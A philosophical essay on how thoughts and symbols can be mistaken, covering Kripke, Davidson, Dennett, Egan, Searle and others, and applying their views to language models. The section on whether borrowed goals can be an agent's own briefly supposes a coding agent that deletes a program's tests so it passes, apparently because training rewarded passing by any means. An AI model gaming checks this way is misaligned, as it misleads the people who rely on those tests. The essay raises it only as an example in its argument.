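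A calculator doesn't settle the matter either. It too can handle only finitely many numbers, and its parts can fail. Whether a strange output is a malfunction depends on what its designer meant it to compute, so the sceptic can ask the same question about what the designer meant. Ruth Millikan replied in 1990 that natural selection can determine which rule a creature's behaviour should follow, even if the creature has no idea of the rule. A male hoverfly has the function of following the rule that explains why his ancestors caught females, and adding an arbitrary exception for cases that never came up would explain nothing more. This answer works well for hoverflies but is harder to apply to addition, where the function would have to come from learning and cover sums that nobody has done.

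On the proposal that Kripke presents as Wittgenstein's, there is no such fact about the man considered alone. We say that someone means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct him when they don't. It is doubtful that Wittgenstein held this view, and Kripke does not clearly endorse it.

Davidson doubts that a speaker has to use words as others do. If the last two people on Earth spoke Sherpa and English, they could learn to understand each other without using the same words. He therefore judges a speaker by her own intention, so she goes wrong when she fails to speak in a way that will get her understood as she intended. But an intention has content too, and the sceptic can ask what makes hers an intention to speak of plus. Davidson also says that the longer we succeed in interpreting someone as adding, the more reason we have to expect her to continue. That explains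 how we could know what she means, but not what makes her answer wrong if she then says 115.

### Surprise and the second person

Davidson did not claim that these remarks rule out a language only one person understands. He had a separate argument against such a language, which applies to thought as well as speech. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), he argues that a creature has thoughts only if it can interpret what another creature says. His reasons are that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken, and that people get that understanding from interpreting one another.

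"Rational Animals" argues in two steps, the first of which is that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. Davidson imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding none. To be surprised, he must notice that his belief has changed and come to think that the earlier one was false, which is a belief about a belief. A creature with no beliefs could be startled by a loud noise, but it could not be surprised in this way. Davidson holds that having any belief requires having a general stock of beliefs, and that nobody could have that stock without being open to such surprises.

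The second step is that the concept of belief requires language. Having that concept means understanding that things may not be as one believes. Two people who talk to each other must understand this, because they can disagree only if they have the same world in mind. Davidson admits that he cannot prove there is no other way to acquire this understanding, so he offers an analogy. Someone bolted to the ground can tell an object's direction but not its distance. Someone who can move can sight the object from a second place and work out the distance from where the two lines cross. Davidson calls the corresponding relation between two creatures and an object triangulation.

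Davidson's essay "The Second Person" considers a child who learns to say "table" because an adult rewards her for saying it when there is a table in front of her. It seems obvious that she is responding to the table, but the stimulation of her nerve endings is a more reliable cause of the word. This raises the distality problem of why she is responding to the table rather than to the stimulation. Davidson answers that the adult also responds to tables and finds the child's utterances similar to one another. Causal chains run from the table to both the child and the adult. The child's nerve endings belong only to her chain, so the shared cause is the table.

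Triangulation helps less with the disjunction problem. Suppose the woman at the fence has a companion, and on dark nights they both say "horse" when they see the same cows. Nothing in their reactions to each other reveals the mistake. Davidson grants that other people can be wrong and that agreement does not define truth. He claims that each creature comes to expect something in the world when it perceives the other's reaction, and that these expectations sometimes fail. This seems to explain how people could get the idea of error better than it explains which of their responses are errors.

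*Triangulating on Thought and Norms* considers another objection from critics, that if a solitary creature cannot have thoughts with content, adding a second creature in the same position may not help. The example of the child hides this difficulty, because the adult can already think about tables. Davidson allows that fish in a shoal and monkeys that give alarm calls form simple triangles, but he does not credit them with beliefs. On his account, thought also requires language, but sentences express content, so the account assumes what a physicalist wants it to explain. Davidson accepts this. He thinks belief, desire, intention and language depend on one another too closely to have emerged one by one, and that we have no vocabulary for describing a half-formed mind.

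### Infants and other animals

Dogs, frogs and babies seem to get things wrong without any idea of error. Davidson discusses Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves unseen and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up at the oak. Malcolm thought it right to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks whether the dog also believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, which is the same tree. This is a real question about a person, but it is hard to know what would count as an answer for a dog. He concedes that the example suggests only that there cannot be *much* thought without language.

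*Davidson on Believers* (Roskies, 2015) argues that Davidson's main argument is invalid because its premises are all true only if "concept of belief" changes meaning between them. Roskies considers three meanings. The first is the full concept, which psychologists test by asking whether a child can predict what someone with a false belief will do. Many three-year-olds fail the standard version of this test, and it would be odd to conclude that they have no beliefs about where their toys are. The second is a bare grasp that the world is independent of oneself. The third, between these two, is an ability to attribute some mental states to others. The second and third are more plausible requirements for having beliefs, but there is evidence that creatures without language meet them. Roskies notes that recent work by the psychologist Susan Carey, unpublished at the time, had called some of the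 experimental evidence into question.

She also finds it arbitrary that Davidson gives language so much authority. He thinks we find out what people believe by looking for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of their behaviour, and he would not deny beliefs to a person who stayed silent. Animals' behaviour often makes sense in the same way, and some forage about as efficiently as possible. Even if only speakers could have beliefs, speech would not be the only evidence of them. A rash is evidence of Lyme disease, although some people with a rash don't have the disease and some with the disease have no rash.

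Davidson replies that talk of beliefs can be useful even where there are none. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might predict one very well by supposing that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. Similarly, a mouse can tell cats from trees, but it lacks the concept of a cat because it cannot understand the idea of mistaking something else for a cat.

Even on this reply, teleosemantics can still count the frog's state as a misrepresentation, because Davidson denies only that such a state is a belief. His argument therefore supports at most a condition on the kind of thought that people express in sentences. Infants are a problem even for that condition, since a child presumably has to notice when things go wrong before she can learn the words for it.

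### Errors a system can detect

Bickhard holds that a state represents something *for the system* only if the system itself could detect that the state was wrong. Otherwise, the state has content only for an observer. This requires more than having a function but less than understanding what an error is. He also argues that a system that cannot detect its errors cannot be guided by them, and so cannot learn new representations from them.

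He thinks that causal theories and teleosemantics both fail this test. A frog knows nothing of its evolutionary history, so it cannot compare what its state was selected to represent with the pebble in front of it. He also has a counterexample to Fodor's asymmetric dependence. A signalling molecule binds to the surface of a cell and triggers a useful response inside. A poison that resembles the molecule triggers the same response, and can do so only because the real molecule can. The dependence runs in one direction, as Fodor requires, but a cell that responds to the poison has not formed a false belief. Biologists can explain everything the cell does without mentioning representation.

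In place of these theories, Bickhard describes how an ordinary mechanism could have expectations. A frog sees something small move. A structure in its brain indicates that the frog can now flick its tongue, and that doing so would lead to a certain internal state, such as the one that normally follows swallowing a fly. If there is also a hawk's shadow, another structure may indicate that the frog can jump into the water. The frog selects one of these actions based on their indicated outcomes. If it flicks its tongue and the indicated state does not follow, the indication was false, and the mismatch can affect what the frog does next.

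Bickhard makes the expected outcome internal to avoid the regress that arises if expectations already have content about the outside world. A computer program can point to one of its own possible states without representing it. The indication implies that the surroundings have whatever properties would make the tongue-flick end in that state, and it is true if they do. A child's idea of a toy block is a more complex case. Looking at the block, dropping it and chewing it each indicate that the others are possible, and all three remain possible when she moves the block, but not if somebody burns it.

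This shows how a creature could register a mistake without a concept of belief, but it leaves the content rather unspecific. If a pellet gave the frog the same internal state as a fly, the indication would be true and the frog would have made no error. And when an expectation fails, the frog learns only that something it relied on was false, not what it was. The woman's thought that the animal is a horse is more specific. Bickhard would presumably say that her many connected expectations about the animal's shape, sound and behaviour narrow down what she thinks.

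His criticism of teleosemantics is also too hasty. The woman can discover that she was wrong by shining a torch on the cow. She doesn't need to know what made her state mean *horse*, any more than someone needs to know chemistry to discover that a glass holds gin and not water. A teleosemanticist can accept that detecting one's own errors is an important ability and still say that history determines what counts as an error.

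The account does not exclude machines, and Bickhard explains it using pointers and subroutines, which are ordinary parts of a program. During pre-training, an algorithm outside the network corrects the language model. A model that runs code and reads an error message before trying again comes closer to what he describes, because the failure affects its own later processing. How well models correct themselves is an empirical question, which a later section covers.

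### Commitment and caring

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom argues that the standard for what counts as a mistake comes from how speakers treat one another's claims. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, and it may be as reliable as a person. But Brandom thinks it doesn't grasp what follows from the word. Someone who calls a thing red is committed to its being coloured and cannot also call it green, and others may ask for her reasons. Speakers keep track of what each of them is committed to and which of those commitments they are entitled to, much as players keep score in a game.

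Error then appears as a difference between two people's scores. When the farmer says that the woman took his cow for a horse, he attributes one commitment to her and takes on a different one himself. He could be wrong too, and since anyone's claims are open to challenge, so could the whole village. This improves on the idea that being right means agreeing with the community. But scorekeepers have to treat some moves as correct and others as incorrect, and Brandom does not try to explain correctness in terms of anything more basic. He therefore chooses not to meet the demand that a theory explain meaning without presupposing it.

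Many users already treat a language model as answerable for what it says. They ask it for reasons and expect it to withdraw a claim when they point out a contradiction. A critic will say that the model produces the words of a withdrawal without having been committed to anything. On Brandom's view, whether the model was committed depends on whether it is appropriate to hold it to what it says. People could reasonably disagree about whether this is appropriate when the model loses nothing by being wrong.

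Haugeland thought that having something to lose is essential. In his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language", he wrote that "the trouble with Artificial Intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". In an interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he said that original intentionality requires a difference between being right and being wrong about things, and that this difference must depend on the things themselves. In science, for example, a theory permits only some of the possible results of an experiment, so theory and observation can conflict. Scientists work to remove the conflict, and someone who didn't care about it could not be a scientist. If the conflict persists whatever they do, they have a more demanding responsibility to face the possibility that the whole theory has to be given up.

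A person doesn't have to care about each of her thoughts. A bored passenger who glances out of a train and takes a cow for a horse is wrong even if she doesn't care. Haugeland can reply that she belongs to a community in which people do care, but this makes caring a requirement for the practice rather than for the individual thinker. A machine could then take part in such a practice without caring about anything.

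Haugeland was confident that computers could not take responsibility, because a computer cannot refuse to execute its highest-priority program, whereas a person can refuse an order on grounds of conscience. He called it absurd, "and even vile", to suppose that conscience is just another program with a higher priority. But in the same interview he criticises John Searle's Chinese room argument, which imagines a man following rules for answering questions in a language he doesn't know. Haugeland objects that nobody ever expected the processor to understand Chinese, only the whole system of which it is a part. By the same reasoning, a system might be able to refuse a request even though its processor cannot refuse an instruction, just as a person can refuse an order on grounds of conscience even though their neurons cannot refuse to fire on those grounds.

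In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith develops Haugeland's view into a distinction between reckoning and judgement. Reckoning is calculation with representations, at which computers may be far better than people. Judgement requires a system to distinguish its representations from the things they represent, and to defer to those things when the two conflict. A system that labels photographs can assign "horse" a probability of 90%, but on Smith's view it has no sense that an actual animal beyond the photograph makes the label right or wrong. Smith thought that the AI systems of his time only reckoned, though he did not argue that no machine could ever do more. Because his requirement concerns how a system is oriented towards the world, higher test scores alone would not show that a system meets it, and it is difficult to say what evidence would.

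### Whether a borrowed goal can be a system's own

If a thinker has to care about something, it needs goals, and one argument against AI agents is that they have none of their own. An agent books a flight or repairs a program because people trained it and then told it what to do. Human goals explain its behaviour, so there is no need to credit it with mental states. Davidson seems to reason similarly about the missile when he says we know that it does not want to destroy the aeroplane, because people who had that desire designed it to move as it does.

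Where a goal came from does not determine whose goal it is. A woman may want to be a doctor only because her parents brought her up to want it, but she still wants it. Natural selection gave people thirst, but the thirst is still theirs. An agent can also have mental states while its goal depends on what someone else wants now. A human assistant would stop booking a flight if her employer changed his mind, and she has mental states throughout. So the fact that an AI agent would stop when its user changed his mind does not show that it lacks goals of its own.

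Human goals also leave some of an agent's behaviour unexplained. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make a failing program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests, which nobody wanted. The explanation has to include how the agent itself treated the request, which may reflect training that rewarded passing tests by any means. This doesn't prove that the agent has desires, because a badly designed thermostat can also do what nobody wanted. But it does mean we can't conclude that an agent has no mental states just because its goals come from people.

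Davidson did not rely on origins alone. He adds that the missile lacks the potential for the rich range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have, and he leaves open whether computers' origins are all that prevents them from being rational. Other philosophers leave origins out. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models satisfy key conditions of the main theories of representation, including the causal, structural and teleosemantic ones. Neither proposal would satisfy Haugeland. He could accept that an agent represents its task and chooses its steps, and still ask whether booking the wrong flight matters to the agent.

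## The view that meaning depends on interpretation

People usually predict what an AI agent will do next by considering its goals and information rather than studying its weights. They might assume that it is trying to book a flight, note which fares it has found, and work out what it would be sensible to do. Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. An interpreter treats a system as rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and expects it to act in ways that would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. On Dennett's view, a system has the beliefs and desires that the most successful such interpretation assigns to it, and no deeper fact about its brain or circuits could show that interpretation to be wrong. Philosophers call views like this interpretationism. Donald Davidson also held one, though he had stricter requirements for having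 beliefs.

Suppose the woman at the fence says "horse" and takes out a sugar lump that she carries for horses. An interpreter who credits her with the false belief that the animal is a horse can predict what she does. If the interpreter instead credits her with the belief that it is either a horse or a cow seen at night, her belief is true, but it no longer explains why she reached for the sugar. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, grants that one can always make a belief true by adding alternatives to it. Doing so makes the interpretation less useful, and for him usefulness is part of what makes an interpretation correct.

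### The coin machine in Panama

Dennett's main example is an American vending machine, which he calls a two-bitser because "two bits" is slang for a quarter. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine goes into a state Dennett labels Q and accepts the coin. Certain metal slugs also put it into Q. A better detector would cost the owners more than they lose to slugs, so they put up with these mistakes. Q means "US quarter" and not "US quarter or slug" only because the people who build and use the machine want it to collect quarters.

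American mints struck quarter-balboas for Panama from the same stock as US quarters. According to Dennett, vending machines cannot distinguish US quarters from the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984. If a company moves a machine from the United States to Panama to collect quarter-balboas, accepting one is no longer a mistake, but accepting a US quarter is.

| Object that the machine accepts | In the United States | After redeployment in Panama |
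|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Correct | Error |
| Panamanian quarter-balboa | Error | Correct |
| Slug of kind K | Error | Error |

Although nothing inside the machine has changed, the right description of what it does on its first day in Panama depends on how it got there. If the holder of the local Pepsi franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, it identifies the first one correctly, even after ten years of American sales. If it arrived by accident, Dennett says that its first response means nothing, but that later ones will count as correct once somebody recognizes its value and starts using it.

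Fodor told Dennett that such cases were irrelevant to the mind, because machines have only derived intentionality. Dennett thinks the same rules apply to people. He imagines taking a man called Jones to a planet that has no horses but has schmorses, a different species that looks just like them. Jones sees a schmorse through the window. Someone who believes in original intentionality will say there is a fact about whether Jones wrongly believes that he sees a horse or rightly believes that he sees a schmorse, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett denies that there has to be any such fact beyond what a good interpretation of Jones supplies.

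### Whether human meaning is derived too

Dennett asks us to imagine someone who wants to live in the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by sleeping in a capsule until 2401. She builds a robot to carry the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, and she will not be awake to direct it. It may make long plans of its own, and another robot may persuade it to stop protecting her. Anyone who holds that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that this robot never really plans or sees anything, since she built it to serve her ends.

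Richard Dawkins described living bodies as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. Dennett argues that if a robot's intentionality is derived because it was built to serve its makers' purposes, ours is derived too. He traces our intentionality to natural selection, which has no foresight and represents nothing, yet favours a design for one effect and not another.

Dretske replied in correspondence that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, though not at the moment of its creation. A robot's states might get definite meanings from what it learned in its first days or years. Dennett answers that if learning can give states definite meanings within one lifetime, natural selection can do the same for innate states over many generations. He also doubts that either process gives a state exactly one meaning.

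The argument about the robot depends on what "derived" means. *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist* (Neander, 2015) defines derived intentionality as intentionality that comes from other intentionality, while original intentionality may come from natural facts that involve none. If natural selection represents nothing, human thoughts have original intentionality in this sense, and a teleosemanticist could accept everything Dennett says about genes. Dennett calls our intentionality derived because he is willing to credit natural selection with a kind of intentionality. His disagreement with most teleosemanticists is therefore mainly about whether the history of selection determines what a state means.

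Dennett thinks that there is often no fact about exactly what a mechanism represents. Many animals have visual mechanisms that respond strongly to patterns with left-right symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that, before there were buildings, almost the only such pattern in nature was another animal facing the viewer. The mechanism can be described as signaling symmetry, in which case a church front sets it off correctly, or as signaling "someone is looking at you", in which case the church front causes a false alarm. The second description explains why the mechanism is worth having, but Dennett sees no fact that makes its exact wording right.

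Dennett even doubts that a designer's intention determines what a thing is for, because a person can set out to make a watch and produce an excellent paperweight instead. He says it is more reliable to judge a thing's purpose by what it does well. This test is hard to apply to his own example of the coin machine, which detects both coins equally well in both countries. Its abilities distinguish the two jobs only if we also consider which coins people in each country want it to collect.

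### Content as a gloss on a calculation

Egan also makes content depend partly on the people who assign it, but she is concerned with the theories that cognitive scientists build and not with the beliefs of whole people. One of her examples is a filter in David Marr's theory of vision (1982), which helps to find sharp changes in brightness. Suppose a row of points on the retina has brightness values of 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50. The differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0, and the differences between those are 0, 40, −40 and 0. The jump in brightness is where this last series passes from positive to negative. (The real filter works in two dimensions and also smooths the image.)

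According to Egan, the theory itself describes this calculation and needs only mathematical content, in which the filter's inputs and outputs represent numbers. A vision scientist will add that the output represents the edge of an object, to show how the calculation helps an animal see. Egan calls this addition an "intentional gloss". In dim light, a shadow might produce the same six values. The filter would still calculate correctly, and it would misrepresent the shadow as an edge only relative to the task of seeing where things are. If the same filter were part of an auditory system, scientists would give its states a different gloss.

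Egan illustrates the role of convenience with an imaginary mechanism called Visua, whose states vary with edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an exact duplicate vary with shadows and still help creatures see their surroundings. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows. Egan imagines that the book sells badly because readers on each planet want to know how their own eyes work. No physical relation makes "edge" the correct content rather than "edgedow", but "edge" gives people on Earth a better explanation.

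Neander doubts that content pragmatism is a stable position. As she describes it, the pragmatist says that content is not real but that scientists should go on assigning it in whatever way suits their explanatory aims. (Neander does not claim that this is exactly Egan's view.) But those aims also have content, since a scientist can aim to explain vision rather than how geese fly. If the pragmatist leaves the content of those aims unexplained, she seems to treat it as a basic feature of the world, as a dualist does. If she expects science to stop using content eventually, she is an eliminativist who accepts its use for now. If she thinks content will always be useful, all things considered, it is hard to see why she denies that it is real, and naturalists are then right to ask what it depends on.

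Neander also argues that different aims need not produce rival contents. A toad hunts things that move like worms. An ecologist may call these things prey, and a biologist who studies the toad's fitness may call them food, but neither has to assume that the toad represents them as prey or as food. Only an explanation of the toad's own abilities requires a claim about what it represents. Different abilities may add to the content without changing what is already there, as when the same state represents both a worm-like movement and its location.

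Egan can answer the point about aims because she treats human intentionality as something for cognitive science to explain. She can accept that scientists have aims and admit that her account does not yet explain them, which leaves a large gap in the account but does not make it contradictory. In reply to Neander, she proposed that content is an idealisation, like the frictionless planes that physicists may always find useful in calculations although none exist. This reply seems promising to me but incomplete. Frictionless planes are useful because some real surfaces are nearly frictionless, and Egan would have to say what real feature of a brain state comes close to having content.

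This part of the argument applies less to Dennett because he does not say that human intentionality is unreal. He seems closer to a more thorough pragmatism that Neander also describes, according to which whatever remains useful for explanation in the long run is as real as anything can be.

### Objections to interpretationism

Ned Block objected in 1981 that behaviour cannot be all that matters. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in every conversation of up to, say, an hour. It would talk as well as a person, and someone taking the intentional stance could predict its behaviour as well as a person's, but it would only be looking up answers. Defenders reply that nobody could build it. If a conversation has just 100 points at which ten different remarks would make sense, the table needs about 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable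 universe. Any real system that converses well must therefore work in some other way.

Such a machine is impossible, but Block was asking what it takes to have a mind, and the example can still show that good conversation is not enough. An interpretationist can accept that the lookup table would have beliefs, though few people find this credible. She can instead require that the behaviour come about in the right way, but then successful prediction is no longer enough for having beliefs.

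A more practical worry is that language models have memorised their answers. Researchers can check this by testing a network on cases outside its training data. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. At first it answered every training example correctly and did badly on new ones, but after much more training it did well on both. Another network learned to continue games of Othello. Its training data included only three of the four possible opening moves, yet it played equally well after the fourth. These networks were not just looking up stored answers, though this does not show that they had beliefs.

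Another objection is that several interpretations may fit equally well. Beliefs predict actions only together with desires, so an interpreter can change one to compensate for the other. Perhaps the woman believed that the animal was either a horse or a cow at night, and wanted to give sugar to any such animal, which would also explain the sugar lump. But if she shines a torch on the cow and puts the sugar away, this interpretation needs another adjustment, while the ordinary one already predicted what she would do. The more adjustments an interpretation needs, the less it helps to predict anything new.

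Some ties between interpretations will remain. Dennett imagines people who call an explosive marsh gas "glug". They know no chemistry, and the only such gas they have come across is methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, and they call it glug. They are wrong if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon. Dennett thinks there is no answer as to which it means until somebody teaches them the difference. This is reasonable for glug, but it would be much harder to accept for a mistake that matters to the person who makes it. The view doesn't guarantee that ties will arise only over distinctions nobody has drawn.

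The last objection is that interpreters need beliefs of their own. If the woman has beliefs only because someone interprets her, that person needs an interpreter too, and so on without end. Dennett's wording invites this objection. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* mentions that critics have attacked, often intemperately, his idea that intentionality depends on a stance we can choose whether to adopt.

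His best reply is that we don't decide whether the stance works, even though we may be free to adopt it. The patterns that make the woman predictable would exist even if nobody looked at her. What she believes then depends on how well an interpretation *would* work, so no actual interpreter is needed. This stops the regress but doesn't remove the circularity that Cummins warned about, because what it is rational for an agent to do depends on what the agent believes and wants.

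### Predicting what a language model will do

Goldstein and Levinstein apply interpretationism to language models but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. They find some support in experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. After playing the responder, an early version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers as the proposer. Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They break a goal into steps, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails, and it is natural to describe this behavior in terms of what the agents believe and want. But many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and their apparent goals may be a patchwork of tendencies from pre-training, fine-tuning and the user's instructions.

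Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. If a slight change in wording makes a model behave very differently, no single set of beliefs and desires predicts what it does. One response is that each conversation involves a separate agent, so the agent that plays chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Another is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe. The second response is hard to test, because almost any answer the model gives could be an attempt to please someone.

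In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured how far one belief can predict a model's answers to different questions. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolves, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, it judged which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result.

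For each case, the researchers gave the model 16 separate prompts and asked it to reason before answering. In three prompts, they asked how likely the event was, with the answer given as a number from 0 to 1, one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges. In the other 13, they asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these specified the stakes, in three equivalent ways. For example, in one prompt they told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, they offered a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point if not. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet gains 4*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above 20%. In a third, they described missing a case as four times as bad as screening a healthy patient, which also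 implies a threshold of 20%.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers in each case. The chance of a "yes" decision had to rise with *z* according to

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*,

where α and β could differ from one prompt to another but β had to be positive. They estimated these values on some cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from the three statements of probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and also did the reverse.

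For the most capable models, the method ranked two differing answers in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Its predictions accounted for about 60–90% of the variation in these models' answers, while weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers together. The method also worked well for these models on a kind of decision, or an area, that the researchers had left out when estimating the values.

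When the prompt described an action as a bet, less capable models often required a higher probability before they would act. The effect largely disappeared in the strongest model. A model that reacts to bets this way might still have a consistent belief but apply an inconsistent standard to it, just as a person may think something likely but refuse to bet on it. The results are limited because the researchers kept only cases with 16 readable answers, which for Llama 3.1 70B meant 63% of the Werewolf cases.

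This is some of the evidence on stability that Goldstein and Levinstein asked for, and it weakens the objection for capable models. But the prompts varied the decision but not the model's persona or the pressure from a user, and they covered only one-off choices. The prompts also supplied the goals, so the study provides little evidence about whether models have desires of their own.

Smolin and Wilder also looked at whether a belief belongs to a model or to a single conversation. They had two models produce five separate lines of reasoning about a case, then asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. The same model can therefore reach different beliefs in two conversations, though evidence from one still helped somewhat to predict the other.

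An interpretationist can treat all this as evidence that the models have beliefs, at least within these tasks. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs. A spreadsheet that calculated a patient's risk and compared it with the threshold in each question would pass the kidney test perfectly, but most people would not say it believed the patient was ill. The interpretationist can reply that a spreadsheet does little else, and that a model's wider range of behaviour makes it more useful to describe the model as having beliefs.

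The results also leave open what the number *z* is about. The researchers take it to measure the model's belief that the patient has kidney disease, but it might instead measure how strongly a typical doctor would suspect kidney disease after reading the profile. Both interpretations could predict the same 16 answers, but they would differ on whether the model was mistaken about a patient whom most doctors would misjudge. For Dennett, if no further behaviour favoured either interpretation, there would be no fact about which was correct. A causal theorist would look for the answer in what produced the model's states, and a teleosemanticist would look for it in what training selected those states to do.

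People who reject interpretationism can no longer argue that models are too inconsistent for the idea of machine belief to be useful. Those who think that beliefs are internal states also have a reason to look for a state that corresponds to *z*. They might not find one, since the model answered each prompt separately, and its answers may agree only because it made 16 similar calculations from the same patient's profile.

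## The view that meaning depends on consciousness

If a system has thoughts whenever it is useful to interpret it as having them, then any system that answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker must understand Chinese. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tried to show that a system could answer this well without understanding Chinese. He later argued that only a being capable of consciousness can have thoughts that are about anything. Other philosophers have since developed theories in which what a thought is about depends on what it is like to have that thought.

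### The Chinese Room

Searle was responding to programs by the Yale researcher Roger Schank that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. People infer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story does not mention this, and Schank's programs could draw similar conclusions. Some researchers took this to mean that the programs understood the stories.

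Searle imagines doing the program's work himself. He knows no Chinese, and he sits in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing and a set of English rules that tell him which shapes to hand back when he receives certain others. He does not know that the writing contains a story and some questions, or that the shapes he hands back are answers. Eventually the people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, and he still understands no Chinese.

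In 1984 he built this example into a more general argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out:

1. Programs are purely formal. They work on symbols by their shape, not their meaning.
2. Human minds have contents.
3. Working on symbols by their shape is not enough, by itself, to give them content.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough, by itself, for having a mind.

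The room is meant to support the third step. Since Searle assumes that the program performs perfectly, the fluency of current language models does not refute him. In principle, he could run one of these models by hand. Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion weights and needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. At one operation a second, he would spend more than 4,000 years on a single token, and he might never find out what language he was writing. Steven Pinker thinks the slowness misleads us. Waving a magnet by hand produces no visible light, but that does not show that light is not an electromagnetic wave.

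Suppose Searle misreads a rule and returns the symbol for "yes" when someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger. He is mistaken about the rule but has no belief about whether the man ate it. On his account, the answer is false only because the people outside take it as an answer, so its intentionality is derived.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

Defenders of the systems reply agree that the man in the room does not understand Chinese. They say that he is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and his notes, and that the whole system understands. Haugeland's objection about the processor was a version of this reply. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system but still would not know the Chinese word for hamburger.

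Although the man in the Chinese room does not understand Chinese, something in him might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a response by David Cole, who supposes that people ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The program determines the answers, so they need not be true of the man, and they do not draw on his memories or opinions. If anyone understands these questions, it is a second person created by his work, and we can learn nothing about that person from the man's own ignorance of Chinese.

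Searle objects that the part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another. This assumes that the second part does not understand Chinese, which his critics deny. But he is right that they have not shown that there is a second person who does understand it. So neither the example nor the systems reply settles whether symbol manipulation is sufficient for meaning.

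Other critics think the room lacks contact with the world. According to the robot reply, a computer could understand Chinese if it controlled a robot with a camera and arms. Searle points out that these critics concede that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands back move the arms. He doesn't know this, and he understands no more Chinese than before.

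For a causal theorist, it does not matter what the man in the robot's head knows. If horses in front of the robot's camera reliably cause a certain symbol, and the theory's other conditions hold, the symbol means *horse*. A person's neurons do not know anything about horses either. Fodor made the related objection in 1980 that the man may be the wrong kind of causal link between symbols and things, but this does not show that every link is wrong.

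Searle's answer is convincing only if a symbol's meaning must be available to someone's consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his original argument does not directly support this connection, though he relied on it in later summaries. In 1980 he said instead that anything with intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He meant this to be trivial, since it means only that whatever produces thought must be able to produce it. He allowed that other materials might have these powers, just as chemicals other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis.

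### Wanting water and wanting H₂O

Searle argued for a connection between meaning and consciousness in "Consciousness, Explanatory Inversion, and Cognitive Science" (1990) and *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He begins with Frege and Twardowski's point that every thought presents its object in a particular way, which he calls the thought's aspectual shape. A thirsty man who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same substance. His behaviour does not distinguish the two desires, because whenever he reaches for water he also reaches for H₂O. Searle thinks that a description of the man's neurons could not distinguish them either, and that the difference lies in how the water seems to him.

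Unconscious beliefs are a puzzle for this view. A man in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, but he is not conscious of anything, and the belief exists only as a state of his neurons. Searle concludes that this state has its aspectual shape, the particular way it represents its object, only because it could produce a conscious thought with that shape. On this view, brain processes that could never become conscious, such as edge detection in early vision, have no content, although we talk as if they did.

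The weakest part of Searle's argument is the claim that facts about behaviour and neurons cannot settle a thought's content. A man who wants water but has never heard of H₂O may ignore a bottle labelled "H₂O", and a conceptual role theorist can say that the difference between wanting water and wanting H₂O consists in many such dispositions. Searle would answer that any set of dispositions is compatible with more than one content. Kripke's sceptic gives him some support, but the failure to find physical facts that settle content does not show that there are none.

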